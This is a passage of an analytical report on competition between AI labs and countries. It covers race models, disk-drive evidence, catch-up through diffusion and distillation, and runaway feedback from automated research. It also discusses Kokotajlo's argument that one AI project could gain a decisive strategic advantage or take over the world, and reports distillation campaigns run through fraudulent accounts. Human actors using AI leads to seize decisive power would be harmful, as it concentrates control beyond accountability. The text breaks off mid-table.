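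The payoff also includes the cost of research. Two labs that are level may spend so much competing that both would save money if one fell behind. This is also why the leader in the two-stage race with a finish line had no reason to license its breakthrough.

Profits don't always determine whether the gap between the labs widens or narrows, because the labs' efforts and changes in the gap can reinforce each other. In some equilibria that Budd and colleagues found by simulation, the laggard works harder than the leader even though every other effect favors the leader. Two industries with the same profits and costs could therefore evolve differently.

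Hörner (2004), in *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, showed that firms in an endless race don't always compete hardest when they are closest. A firm that is far enough ahead may invest to secure a lasting lead. A firm that is behind may invest to regain the lead, or to keep the gap from growing so large that it can no longer respond. A leader that keeps spending heavily may therefore be trying to end the contest, even though the race has no formal end, rather than responding to pressure from a close rival.

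### Did the leaders in disk drives keep running?

Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, tested whether leaders or followers innovated more among makers of computer disk drives from 1971 to 1988. He measured how advanced each firm was by its drives' storage density, the amount of data that fits in a given area of disk. Patents mattered little in this industry, but the densest drives sold at much higher markups than the rest, so firms had good reason to race.

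Lerner measured whether a firm introduced a denser drive than it had sold before, how large the improvement was, and how long it took. By all three measures, the most innovative firms were those whose best drive was 25 to 74 percent as dense as the industry's best. The leader was less likely to improve its drive, and its improvements were smaller and took longer. Firms with larger sales and firms that specialized in disk drives innovated more, while the number of competitors did not affect the rate of improvement. The difference in innovation between leaders and followers was smaller among firms that made drives for their own use and in periods with many entrants.

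Lerner took the results as support for Reinganum. Gilbert is less sure, because a firm in the middle of the field may find the next improvement easier to make than the leader does. A follower can also improve its own drive a great deal without overtaking anyone. Gilbert points out that Lerner didn't test whether the leader in one year was more likely than other firms to lead in a later year, which would be a more direct test of persistence.

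The number of firms also makes a lasting lead unlikely. Each manufacturer faced about 25 others on average, so with equal effort and ability it had about a 4 percent chance of producing the next leading drive. Even a leader working three times as fast as each rival would have had only an 11 percent chance. Frequent changes of leader would therefore be weak evidence that leaders slacken.

Other studies give a more mixed picture. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry*, which covers disk drives from 1977 to 1997, finds that leadership persists in mature generations of drives, while small firms bring their own innovations to market when they pioneer a new generation. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2011) observes that established firms innovate more slowly than entrants. He built a model of the industry to separate the effects of their reluctance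 to undercut their own products, their wish to preempt rivals, and differences in cost. Outside disk drives, Thompson and Kuhn (2017) compared winners and losers of patent races and found that winning led firms to do more follow-on innovation, which counts against any general rule that firms relax after a success.

AI resembles disk drives in some respects. Labs sell successive generations of a product whose performance buyers can compare, and a lab can lose its lead without leaving the market. But there are only a few frontier labs, so a leader that works harder than its rivals has a much better chance of staying ahead than a disk-drive maker had. Labs also use their own models for research, which could make an AI lead last longer, whereas a denser disk drive did little to help its maker design the next one. But catching up may be easier than it was in disk drives if a laggard can learn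 from a leader's released models.

A lasting lead and a temporary one call for different responses. RAND, a US research organization, warns in a report on competition over artificial general intelligence that governments that misjudge a lead could overreact to a temporary one or underestimate how an early advantage becomes durable. Lerner's study gives a reason to doubt that leaders always innovate more, but it doesn't show how quickly AI laggards should catch up.

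### Two AI labs and a market for compute

*The Power Game* (2026) applies the idea of an endless race to two AI labs. The June 2026 draft has no named author and no estimates from data, so this report uses it to illustrate how such a race could work.

A long task fails if any of its steps fails. Suppose a model gets each step wrong 1 percent of the time. It completes a ten-step household task about 90 percent of the time, and halving its error rate raises that to 95 percent. Households gain little from further improvement, but a business can use a better model to attempt longer tasks. If the value of a completed task is proportional to its length, the business does best with tasks of about 100 steps at the 1 percent error rate and about 200 steps at half that rate. The chance of success is about 37 percent in both cases, so halving the error rate doubles the model's value to the business.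 Labs can therefore still have a strong reason to race after ordinary users have stopped noticing improvements.

The state of the game is the capability gap g. In each period, both labs choose how much to train, and the gap then changes to

new gap = (1 − μ)·g + x₁ − x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are the capability gains that the labs buy through training. The imitation rate μ is the share of the gap that disappears in each period without any training by the laggard. Unlike the earlier models, this one has no luck in the progress of research.

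**Defending a lead.** If both labs train equally and μ is 0.2, a lead of 1 shrinks to 0.8, then 0.64, then 0.51. To keep a lead of g, the leader must out-train the laggard by at least μ·g in every period, which is 0.2 for a lead of 1 and 0.4 for a lead of 2. Training that yields a gain of x uses x²/2 units of compute, so if the laggard chooses a gain of 1, the leader needs 44 percent more compute to keep a lead of 1 and 96 percent more to keep a lead of 2. A constant training advantage can sustain a lead no larger than that advantage divided by μ.

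Whether the leader wants to pay for this depends on how much each lab gains from a change in the gap. In the draft's continuous-time approximation, the amount a lab trains is proportional to that gain divided by the price of compute. The principle of Budd and colleagues then needs an extra condition. A wider gap must raise the labs' combined value by enough to make the leader out-train the laggard by μ·g. An earlier version of *The Power Game* gave a related condition for a tie, under which higher stakes make a small lead more likely to grow and faster imitation makes it more likely to disappear. The current version treats that formula only as a local approximation.

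The labs' profits explain the change. Some frontier tasks need solving only once, and the better model is more likely to solve them first. If the leader's model is worth twice as much to producers as the laggard's, the leader has a two-thirds chance of solving such a task first. For tasks that bring in repeated sales, the draft assumes that the labs offer interchangeable services and compete on price, so the leader earns the difference in quality and the laggard earns nothing. Closing half the gap then brings the laggard no immediate profit from repeated sales, but overtaking the leader does. The reward for progress jumps when the labs are level, so a formula based on smooth change can't be exact there.

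The same jump makes a truce unstable in a one-period game. If neither lab trains, either one can gain by training a little, because the benefit rises in proportion to the gain in capability while the cost rises with the square of that gain. When the gain is small enough, the benefit exceeds the cost.

AI labs compete with households for a fixed supply of compute. Suppose the supply is 100 units and households spend a total of 100 on everyday AI, whatever the price. With no training, a unit costs 1. If the labs use 50 units for training, the price rises to 2 and the labs spend 100. If they use 80, the price rises to 5 and they spend 400. Training compute has grown by 60 percent, but spending on it has quadrupled, and the extra money goes to the owners of the compute. Spending can therefore rise much faster than the amount of training, which makes it a poor measure of how fast the labs are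 advancing.

A leader can also sell its rival access to its model. If the leader's model is worth 25 percent more than the rival's, the leader can keep 20 percent of what the rival spends. It will sell only if what the rival learns reduces the leader's future profit by less than that amount. The margin grows with the lead, so the leader may refuse when the labs are nearly level but agree when it is further ahead.

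The draft computes a three-period version of the game but doesn't fit it to real labs. The game can also have several equilibria, so the result depends on which one the modeller selects. The draft's conclusion about lasting leads depends heavily on the imitation rate, μ. A training advantage of 0.2 supports a lead of 2 if μ is 0.1, but only 0.5 if μ is 0.4.

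## A follower that can copy: how diffusion shortens a lead

In *The Power Game*, the lead a lab can keep depends on how much of the gap its rival closes by imitation. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) looks at the same process between two countries developing AI. How long the follower would take to catch up if the leader stopped depends on how much of the follower's progress is its own work.

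### Own research plus a share of the gap

The follower starts six months behind. If F is the leader's capability and B the follower's, then B grows each month by

a·e^(γt)·φ(B)/φ(0) + δ·max(F − B, 0).

The first term is the follower's own research. Its speed starts at a and is multiplied by e^(γt) as the follower acquires more computing power and by φ(B)/φ(0) as its models get better at helping with research. The second term is diffusion, which closes a fixed share δ of the gap each month. If the follower overtakes the leader, the second term drops to zero because there is nothing left to copy.

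Gan also works through a simpler version in which the follower's own research runs at a constant speed a. Suppose we measure capability in months of the leader's normal progress, so the leader gains 1 unit a month and the follower is 6 units behind. To stay six months behind, the follower must also gain 1 unit a month, which requires a + 6δ = 1. Many combinations of a and δ satisfy this, so as long as the leader keeps advancing, a follower that does all its own research can look the same from outside as one that copies nearly everything.

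The difference would show if the leader stopped. Gan takes the figures for this case from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by a forecasting group. It puts the US lead over China at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. A six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up imply that a is 0.20 and δ is 0.133, so diffusion supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress at the start. After the leader halts, the simple version gives these figures:

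| Months since the leader halted | Gap left | Follower's monthly progress | Share of it from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 80% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 | 70% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 | 55% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 33% |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 | 0% |

The follower makes more progress in the first three months than in the last six. As it gets closer to the leader, it has less to copy and must rely on its own slow research for the rest.

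### Two measures of one lead

Gan calls the six months the calendar lag, which is the time since the leader stood where the follower stands now. The twelve months are the catch-up time, or how long the leader could halt and still be ahead. With constant research speed and a gap of G, the catch-up time is

T = ln(1 + δG/a)/δ.

The follower reaches the leader's present level in six months if the leader keeps going, but needs twelve if the leader stops, because it no longer gets help from the leader's new advances. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) makes the same point about a possible American slowdown. It divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, and argues that the gap that matters is the one that would exist if American labs slowed down. Most published gaps are calendar lags.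 *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01) notes that a backward-looking gap can be measured from past results, while a forward-looking one is a forecast.

The same calendar lag is compatible with very different catch-up times. Gan's full calibration, in which compute doubles every six months, gives the following results for followers that all start six months behind:

| Diffusion's share of the follower's initial progress | Own research speed, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time |
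|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 months |
| 0% | 1.00 | 4.4 months |

The follower in the last row has as much compute as the leader. It catches up in less than six months because it now has more compute than the leader had when it made the same progress. Catch-up time can also shrink while the gap stays the same. If both countries froze their capabilities for a year but kept adding chips, a follower that then resumed work would need 8.6 months to catch up instead of 12.

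The weak point is the 81 percent figure for diffusion's share, which nobody has measured. Gan infers it from the AI Futures Project's guess about how long China would take to catch up, and a small change in that guess changes the figure a lot. In the simple version, a catch-up time of eight months would make it 45 percent, and eighteen months would make it 94 percent.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) partly tests Gan's second term. It predicts how well a developer's new model will do at a given kind of task from the scores of the developer's previous model and of its best rival. If the term is right, a better rival should predict a better new model, because there is more to copy. Developers did improve most where they lagged, but the study found no evidence that a stronger rival made a difference. Laggards may have caught up simply because the first improvements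 are the easiest. The data are observational and can't rule out copying, but they show that a closing gap isn't proof of copying.

### From countries to labs

Nothing in Gan's equation is specific to countries, so it can also describe labs, though the country-level numbers fit labs less well. Two labs in the same city can hire each other's staff, which raises δ, and they may have similar amounts of compute, which raises a. If a lab is two months ahead of a rival with equal compute, Gan's formula gives a catch-up time of only 1.8 months, even if the rival copies nothing.

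When a country halts, all its labs stop and the follower runs out of things to copy, but when only one lab halts, the follower can still copy from the others. In the simple example, if a second lab was level with the one that halted, the follower would keep up its full speed by learning from the second lab, and would catch up with the halted lab in six months instead of twelve. A lab with close rivals therefore can't count on the extra time that Gan finds for a country.

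Leaders also copy followers. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes prominent American developers that build products on Chinese open models, which anyone can download. Gan's equation has no term for what a leader learns from its follower.

### Starting from the leader's latest model

According to one argument, a fast follower can overtake the leader. Suppose a leader uses its sixth model to train a seventh, and the seventh to train an eighth. A follower that gets hold of the eighth can use it to build a ninth. The follower would then be in the lead, having spent far less on research because it never had to develop the earlier models. If this is right, AI that helps to build better AI gives the leader less protection than many people expect.

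The argument works only if the follower builds the ninth model before the leader does, even though the leader had the eighth model first. Suppose each generation takes the leader six months, and the follower needs three months to train a model that matches the leader's latest. If the leader releases the eighth model on the day it is ready, the follower has three months left to do what takes the leader six. If the leader first uses the model privately for two months, the follower has one month left. The follower's chances are better if it can skip the copying and use the released model for research right away. It then has the full six months if the leader releases at once, and with equal resources the two would tie.

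Followers do use rivals' models this way. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory by the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, reports that the Chinese lab MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to write and analyze its own software.

A leader can respond by keeping its best models to itself. It might release a weaker general model, a strong model with a narrow purpose, or only products made by its best models. It can also limit how much outsiders use a model or hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful as training data. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that might agree to slow down. In that model, a longer delay before deployment lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

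We can add such a delay to the simple version of Gan's model. If the follower can copy only what the leader has released, each month of delay before release adds a month to the lead, so if the leader holds each advance back for three months, the gap settles at nine months instead of six.

Secrecy reduces the leader's revenue. For three months in every generation, customers get the old model, and some will switch to a competitor that has released something better. With less income, the leader can afford less research. In the same example, the leader would lose the whole benefit of secrecy if its research slowed by 28 percent. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so this would mean losing about half its research compute. Secrecy would therefore still be worthwhile after a modest loss of sales for a lab that cares only about its lead, but a lab that has to satisfy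 investors may decide to release sooner.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that labs will go this far. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he argues that selling programmers direct access to models is too basic to the business for any leading lab to risk giving it up. He also thinks that fully preventing distillation is nearly impossible while labs sell that access. Secrecy also doesn't stop a spy from stealing the model itself.

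Partial restrictions would take time to work. If the leader halved δ, the gap in the simple example would eventually double to twelve months, but it would be only eight months after half a year and a little over nine after a year. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (Why have American models pulled ahead again?), the Chinese entrepreneur 祁 (2026) thinks that American companies' efforts to reduce diffusion are part of the reason. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had fallen to twelfth in one ranking. But the ranking's organizers had just switched to harder tests, and the same model came fourth on the old ones, so the fall is poor evidence of a sudden change in the gap.

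### Competing with a tenth of the compute

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether labs with about a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up by using it more efficiently. According to Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) combined. An efficient technique narrows such a gap only if it helps the lab with less compute more, because if both labs become twice as efficient, the gap is still tenfold.

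**Own innovation.** A lab that is short of compute has a strong reason to save it, and a failed gamble on a small training run wastes less than one on a large run. DeepSeek, another Chinese lab, has produced several well-known efficiency techniques. But researchers need compute to find out what works, and labs use more of it on experiments than on final training runs. Some inventions also save more at larger scales, which favors labs with more chips. Richer labs can also pay researchers more. Epoch AI puts the pay of junior researchers at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI, both rich in compute, developed modern language models and reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Epoch AI concludes that this route probably favors the richer labs, although it is the only one of the three that could take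 a poorer lab past the frontier.

**Replication.** A lab can also rebuild a rival's invention using public information, gossip or new hires. Just knowing that something is possible helps. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a rough equivalent in about seven months from only an outline of the design. Its program scored 80 on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2, and used perhaps half the compute. Several labs likewise produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first.

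Epoch AI doubts that this can make up for a tenfold gap. Even a lab that fully understood a new model at release would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep advancing in that time. Richer labs can copy too, and they hire researchers from poorer ones. If replication replaced original research, followers should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their compute on final training. In a separate comparison with OpenAI, Epoch AI found this pattern at MiniMax but not at Z.ai. Both still spent most of their research compute on things other than final training, and three companies are too few to show whether followers generally replace research with replication.

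**Distillation.** Training on a stronger model's outputs looks more promising. DeepSeek used its R1 reasoning model, which has 37 billion active parameters (the adjustable numbers that the model uses at each step), to train a series of smaller models. The results show how much survives:

| Model | Active parameters | Mathematics test (MATH) | Science test (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 97% | 72% |
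| Distilled | 32 billion | 94% | 62% |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 93% | 49% |
| Distilled | 1.5 billion | 84% | 34% |

A model a fifth the size of R1 is nearly as good at mathematics but much worse at science. Epoch AI estimates that reaching the same scores without distillation would have taken several times as much training for the science test and hundreds of times as much or more for the mathematics test. A follower can therefore match a leader on one skill with far less training, but matching it on all skills is harder. Broader comparisons suggest smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, and distillation was only one of the methods used.

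A follower doesn't need to copy much material. R1's smaller versions needed about 4 billion tokens (word fragments) of R1's output. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Most of the exchanges went to MiniMax. DeepSeek's share was about 150,000, which Lambert considers too few to have made a noticeable difference. He estimates that the other two labs together got 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully.

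People disagree about how much followers depend on distillation. The three security agencies call it the core of the Chinese labs' strategy, but their evidence mostly concerns the scale of the copying, and some of it is hard to follow. They say that DeepSeek copied from Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, confirms that the practice is widespread and growing more sophisticated. How much it adds to a finished model is a separate question. Lambert doesn't think it is crucial. He points out that other models' outputs can't replace reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through its own trial and error, and that most of the compute for this goes into generating the model's own attempts.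 *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), written from inside a lab that distills other companies' models, agrees that copied data mostly gives a model a start and that the large gains come from later reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI thinks distillation probably narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it, but calls this a weak guess. The estimates combine savings in data, model size and compute, which aren't interchangeable, and distilled models may do better on popular tests than in ordinary use. But the case for a limit on how much distillation helps doesn't depend much on the exact figure, because followers can't copy the expensive part of the work.

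### What it takes to overtake

As in *The Power Game*, the lead settles at the leader's advantage divided by the rate of copying. For a leader that advances at a steady speed s, the simple version of Gan's model gives a gap of

(s − a)/δ.

With the earlier figures and s = 1, this is six months. However fast diffusion becomes, the leader stays ahead as long as its total rate of progress, s, is greater than the rate of the follower's own research, a. If the leader drops to half speed, its lead shrinks from 6 units to 2.2, but the follower still doesn't overtake it. Gan finds that if every lab published its findings immediately, the labs would slow to the pace they would choose together.

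In the full calibration, the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's full speed when both have the same capability. The leader normally puts half its compute into research and could cut that share to just under 1 percent without losing its place. If the leader stopped for three years while the follower kept going, the follower would overtake it. But the follower would then have nobody to copy from, and the leader would still be first to build an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

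The 13 percent comes from the same guess as the 81 percent, so it is no more reliable. Epoch AI's figures give a rough alternative. With a tenth of the leader's compute and Gan's square-root rule, a follower's research would run at about 32 percent of the leader's speed. If distillation made its compute four times as effective, it would run at 63 percent. But distillation would help only while the follower was catching up to what the leader had already done, so the follower's speed would fall back to 32 percent at the frontier.

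Copying can therefore produce leapfrogging if the follower, once it has caught up, does original research at least as fast as the leader. It could reach that speed by closing the compute gap or finding a much better method, or the leader could slow down. In a race decided by random breakthroughs, even a slower follower would sometimes pull ahead by luck. If breakthrough rates were proportional to research speeds, a follower that had drawn level would make the next breakthrough 24 percent of the time at 32 percent of the leader's speed, and half the time at equal speed.

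A copied model doesn't have to be worse than its teacher. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, was once better than the company's larger model, Opus, and he attributes much of this to distillation from Opus. But Sonnet's developers could use all of Anthropic's compute and research. A follower might also combine the best skills of several leaders, which the security agencies say Chinese labs are trying to do.

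Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. Gan's model predicts that a follower with little compute of its own will stay behind, though a follower that copied nothing could show the same lag. The model gives much less reason to expect a fixed order among labs with similar compute. A lab that has just lost the lead can copy too, so the new leader may not stay in front for long.

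## When each breakthrough speeds the next: can a lead feed on itself?

A new leader may not stay in front for long if its rivals can copy it, unless leading also makes a lab faster. That could happen once AI does much of the work of AI research. The first lab to build a good automated researcher can use it to reach the next breakthrough sooner, which gives it an even better automated researcher. Its rivals are still working with the previous version.

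*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes this process in detail. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, summarizes the plot in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. AI makes software progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 and comes close to automating all coding by early 2027. Superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, follows about a year later. China steals the leading American company's model early in 2027 and is only a few months behind when the company has to decide whether to slow down.

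### A one-stage lead with feedback

If labs advance at fixed and equal speeds, a one-stage lead matters less when more stages remain. With no finish line, it hardly matters, because the follower is certain to catch up eventually and the labs will keep swapping places forever.

Feedback changes this. Suppose each breakthrough doubles a lab's breakthrough rate. A lab that is one stage ahead is then twice as fast as its rival and has a 2/3 chance of making the next breakthrough first. A lab that is two stages ahead is four times as fast, and its chance is 4/5. The follower may still get lucky early on, but its chances shrink each time the leader makes another breakthrough. The table shows what happens in an endless race if the labs are otherwise identical and neither can copy the other.

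| Increase in speed from each breakthrough | Leader's chance of making the next one | Chance that the follower ever draws level | Chance that today's leader ends up ahead for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% | Nobody does |
| 10% | 52% | 76% | 62% |
| 50% | 60% | 52% | 74% |
| 100% | 67% | 39% | 80% |

Even a 10 percent increase is enough to give the race a permanent winner, though it takes a long time and today's leader is only a modest favorite. With doubling, the odds are the same as in Vickers's tug-of-war, but there they resulted from the laggard's discouragement, while here both labs keep working as hard as ever. If the laggard also became discouraged, the lead would be even safer.

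This is the strongest argument for a runaway leader. The leader only has to arrive first and keep its discoveries to itself; it doesn't have to be cleverer, richer or more ruthless than its rivals. But the table measures the lead in stages, and a lead can grow in stages while staying the same in months.

### When growth becomes explosive

New ideas tend to get harder to find, so feedback doesn't always make progress accelerate. Suppose each doubling of software quality lets a lab run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, but the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last. Each doubling still takes only three-quarters as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes 9 and the third takes less than 7. On these assumptions, an infinite number of doublings would take four years in total, but real software would run into physical limits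 first.

If each doubling instead took 2.5 times as much research as the last, the second would take 15 months and the third almost 19. Progress would slow even though AI was doing all the research. The dividing line in this example is a factor of two, where the extra researchers exactly offset the extra difficulty.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive a general version of this condition. They model an economy with several research sectors, where better technology in one sector can speed up research in the others, and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, if these two effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

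The two effects together can make progress accelerate even if neither is strong enough alone. In the example where each doubling takes 2.5 times as much research as the last, suppose the extra income also pays for 30 percent more chips each time. Research capacity then grows by a factor of 2.6 per doubling, just enough for progress to accelerate. But explosive growth can be slow. Here the 12-month doubling time shrinks by only 4 percent at each step, so the explosion takes 26 years.

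Davidson and colleagues get a much faster result from a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In it, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI automates all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Tasks that still need people can slow progress, but they don't prevent the explosion if automation spreads to them quickly enough. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates a 60 percent chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year. The estimate depends on how much automation speeds up research at first, how quickly ideas get harder to find, and how far software is from its physical limits.

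All of this concerns the growth of the field as a whole. If labs published everything, they would share that growth equally. Some of the feedback also passes through companies that sell to several labs. When a leader's AI helps design a better chip, the chipmaker will usually want to sell it to the leader's rivals too. A lab gains on its rivals only from the feedback it can keep to itself, which may be much weaker than the feedback for the whole field.

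### Six months at ten times the speed

Suppose a lab's capability grows at a continuous rate of 1 a year, so that it multiplies by about 2.7 every year. A follower is on the same path but six months behind. The leader's capability is then e^0.5, or about 1.65 times the follower's. In general,

capability ratio = e^(growth rate × lag).

If both labs start growing ten times as fast, the ratio and the lag can't both stay the same. If the lag stays at six months, the ratio rises from 1.65 to e^5, or about 148. If the ratio stays at 1.65 because ideas leak, the lag shrinks to about 18 days.

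| Growth compared with before | Capability ratio if the lag stays at six months | Lag if the ratio stays at 1.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 1.65 | 6 months |
| 3 times as fast | 4.5 | 2 months |
| 10 times as fast | 148 | 0.6 months |

In the simple version of Gan's model, where the gap settles at (s − a)/δ, which of the two outcomes occurs depends on whether copying speeds up along with research. With the earlier figures, the leader's speed s is 1 unit a month and the follower is 6 units, or six months, behind. If both labs' research becomes ten times as fast and the copying rate δ doesn't change, the gap grows to 60 units, but the follower now covers 10 units a month, so it is still six months behind. If copying also becomes ten times as fast, the gap stays at 6 units and the lag falls to 0.6 months.

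Whether a lead can feed on itself depends on whether automation speeds up copying as much as it speeds up research. Automated researchers should be good at reconstructing a rival's method from a few hints or from its model's outputs. But leaks through staff moves or spying depend more on people, and there is no obvious reason for them to become ten times as frequent.

If only the leader automates its research in the runaway case, with s = 10 and the follower's own speed still at 0.2, the leader becomes more than 450 times as capable as the follower, yet the lag rises only from 6 months to 7.4. When copying closes a fixed share of the gap each month, the follower gains more from copying as it falls further behind, so the lag can never exceed 1/δ, or 7.5 months. This assumption is probably too generous to the follower. A lab hundreds of times less capable than the leader might not understand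 what it was copying, or have enough chips to use it.

### Kokotajlo's argument and its correction

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now heads the AI Futures Project, argued in 2019 that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI advanced gradually. Many people thought this would require a sudden leap by a single project. They expected a "soft takeoff", in which AI would transform the world much as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects contributing.

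Kokotajlo accepted that picture and argued from military history. Since the Industrial Revolution, he thought, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. Steamships with iron hulls, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress became 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should give the same advantage as 30 years had. Technology companies often have leads of that length. A well-funded AI project could use everything that others published while keeping its own discoveries secret, so its lead would grow. He thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that some project would be able to take over the world this way.

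The historical step is open to doubt because an army sent back 30 years would lose the suppliers, fuel and trade routes it depended on. Comparing weapons alone therefore overstates the advantage a lead gives. Kokotajlo identifies a different mistake in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), explaining that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

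He compares two projects that hoard all their ideas to identical cars accelerating onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind when they reach full speed. Now suppose that 90 percent of the leading car's acceleration comes from a strong wind, representing public research, that pushes both cars equally. The distance between the cars still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks a lot.

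As an example of the second case, suppose the leader has 100 more ideas than the follower, and the follower gains 200 ideas a year, which puts it six months behind. Research then speeds up. Both now get 1,800 ideas a year from public sources, while the leader finds another 200 in-house and the follower 160. After a year, the leader is 140 ideas ahead instead of 100. But the follower now gains 1,960 ideas a year, so it needs only 26 days to reach the leader's present position.

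Kokotajlo concludes that if a project produces only a small part of the world's progress, keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century. He withdraws the claim that the leader's advantage would probably last, and says this overturns his main argument. He still believes that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough and that such leads are fairly common.

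The remaining claims establish little without the one he withdrew. If progress becomes ten times faster, the lead a project needs falls from 30 years to 3. But if the ratio of capabilities stays the same, the lead it has also falls to a tenth, say from six months to 18 days, so the project is no closer to a decisive advantage than before. Faster progress helps the leader only if the lead it has shrinks by a smaller factor than the lead it needs. Kokotajlo partly concedes the point in the discussion under his review. When a reader asks whether the lead in ideas is what matters, he answers "Maybe" and says there is probably a better model than his.

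He didn't give up on the conclusion altogether. He thinks it would probably be enough for a single company to do 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also still expects leaks and spying to speed up less than AI research does, which in Gan's terms means δ rises by less than s. But he is no longer sure this would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead.

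### RAND's model: three ways for a gap to grow

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, Sytsma (2026) studies a rivalry between two economies that have artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he assumes can replace human workers in any job. He asks when an early lead fades and when it feeds on itself. Unlike a model of a pure research race, his model includes how a leader uses its AI to earn money and what it does with the proceeds.

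The model follows three gaps between the leader and the follower. The gap in technology, x, measures how good each side's AI is. The gap in deployment, z, measures how widely each side uses it, and the gap in hardware, h, measures how much equipment each has to run it. All three are logarithms, so a gap of 0.5 means that the leader has 1.65 times as much. After any initial advantage has faded, they change at the rates

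dx/dt = λ₁·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = λ₂·z + ρ·x − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = λ₃·h + μ·y.

The λ terms describe how each gap changes by itself. A negative λ means the gap closes, for instance because the follower copies the leader. At −0.14 a year, half the gap disappears in five years. β is how much the leader learns from using its AI more widely, and ρ is how strongly improvements in AI increase its use. If the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware allows, τ holds deployment back. In the last equation, y is the income gap and μ (here reinvestment, not imitation) is how strongly extra income adds to hardware. Income depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery.

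If λ₁ is positive, research is self-improving, and a lead in technology helps the leader extend it, as with the automated researcher. Sytsma assumes that λ₂ is negative, in which case any positive λ₁ makes the gaps widen when hardware is plentiful.

**Learning from deployment.** The gaps can also grow when λ₁ is negative. With plentiful hardware, they widen if

β·ρ > λ₁·λ₂.

The left side is the strength of the loop in which wider use improves the AI and better AI leads to wider use. The right side is the strength of the forces that close the gaps. Suppose both gaps close at 20 percent a year without the loop, so the right side is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the left side is 0.01 and the leader's advantage halves about every seven years. If both are 0.3, the left side is 0.09 and the advantage doubles about every seven years.

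**Reinvestment in hardware.** When hardware is scarce, the leader can't expand its use of AI freely, which might seem to help the follower. But the leader can spend its extra income on more hardware, use more AI and learn more from it. If ordinary capital adjusts quickly, this loop makes the gaps widen when

β·μ > λ₁·(λ₃ + μ).

With λ₁ and λ₃ both at −0.2 and μ at 0.05, β has to exceed 0.6. If the leader reinvests twice as heavily, raising μ to 0.1, β only has to exceed 0.2. Slow investment in ordinary capital delays the effect on incomes, but when hardware is plentiful, it can't turn a growing gap into a shrinking one.

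In Sytsma's model, the technology gap can grow without the follower falling further behind in time. If two economies follow the same accelerating path six months apart, the gap in technology keeps growing although the follower is never more than six months late. The gap still matters in the model because a much richer leader can outspend its rival on the next round of hardware.

### What the simulations assume

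Nobody has measured most of these quantities for AGI, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges.

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
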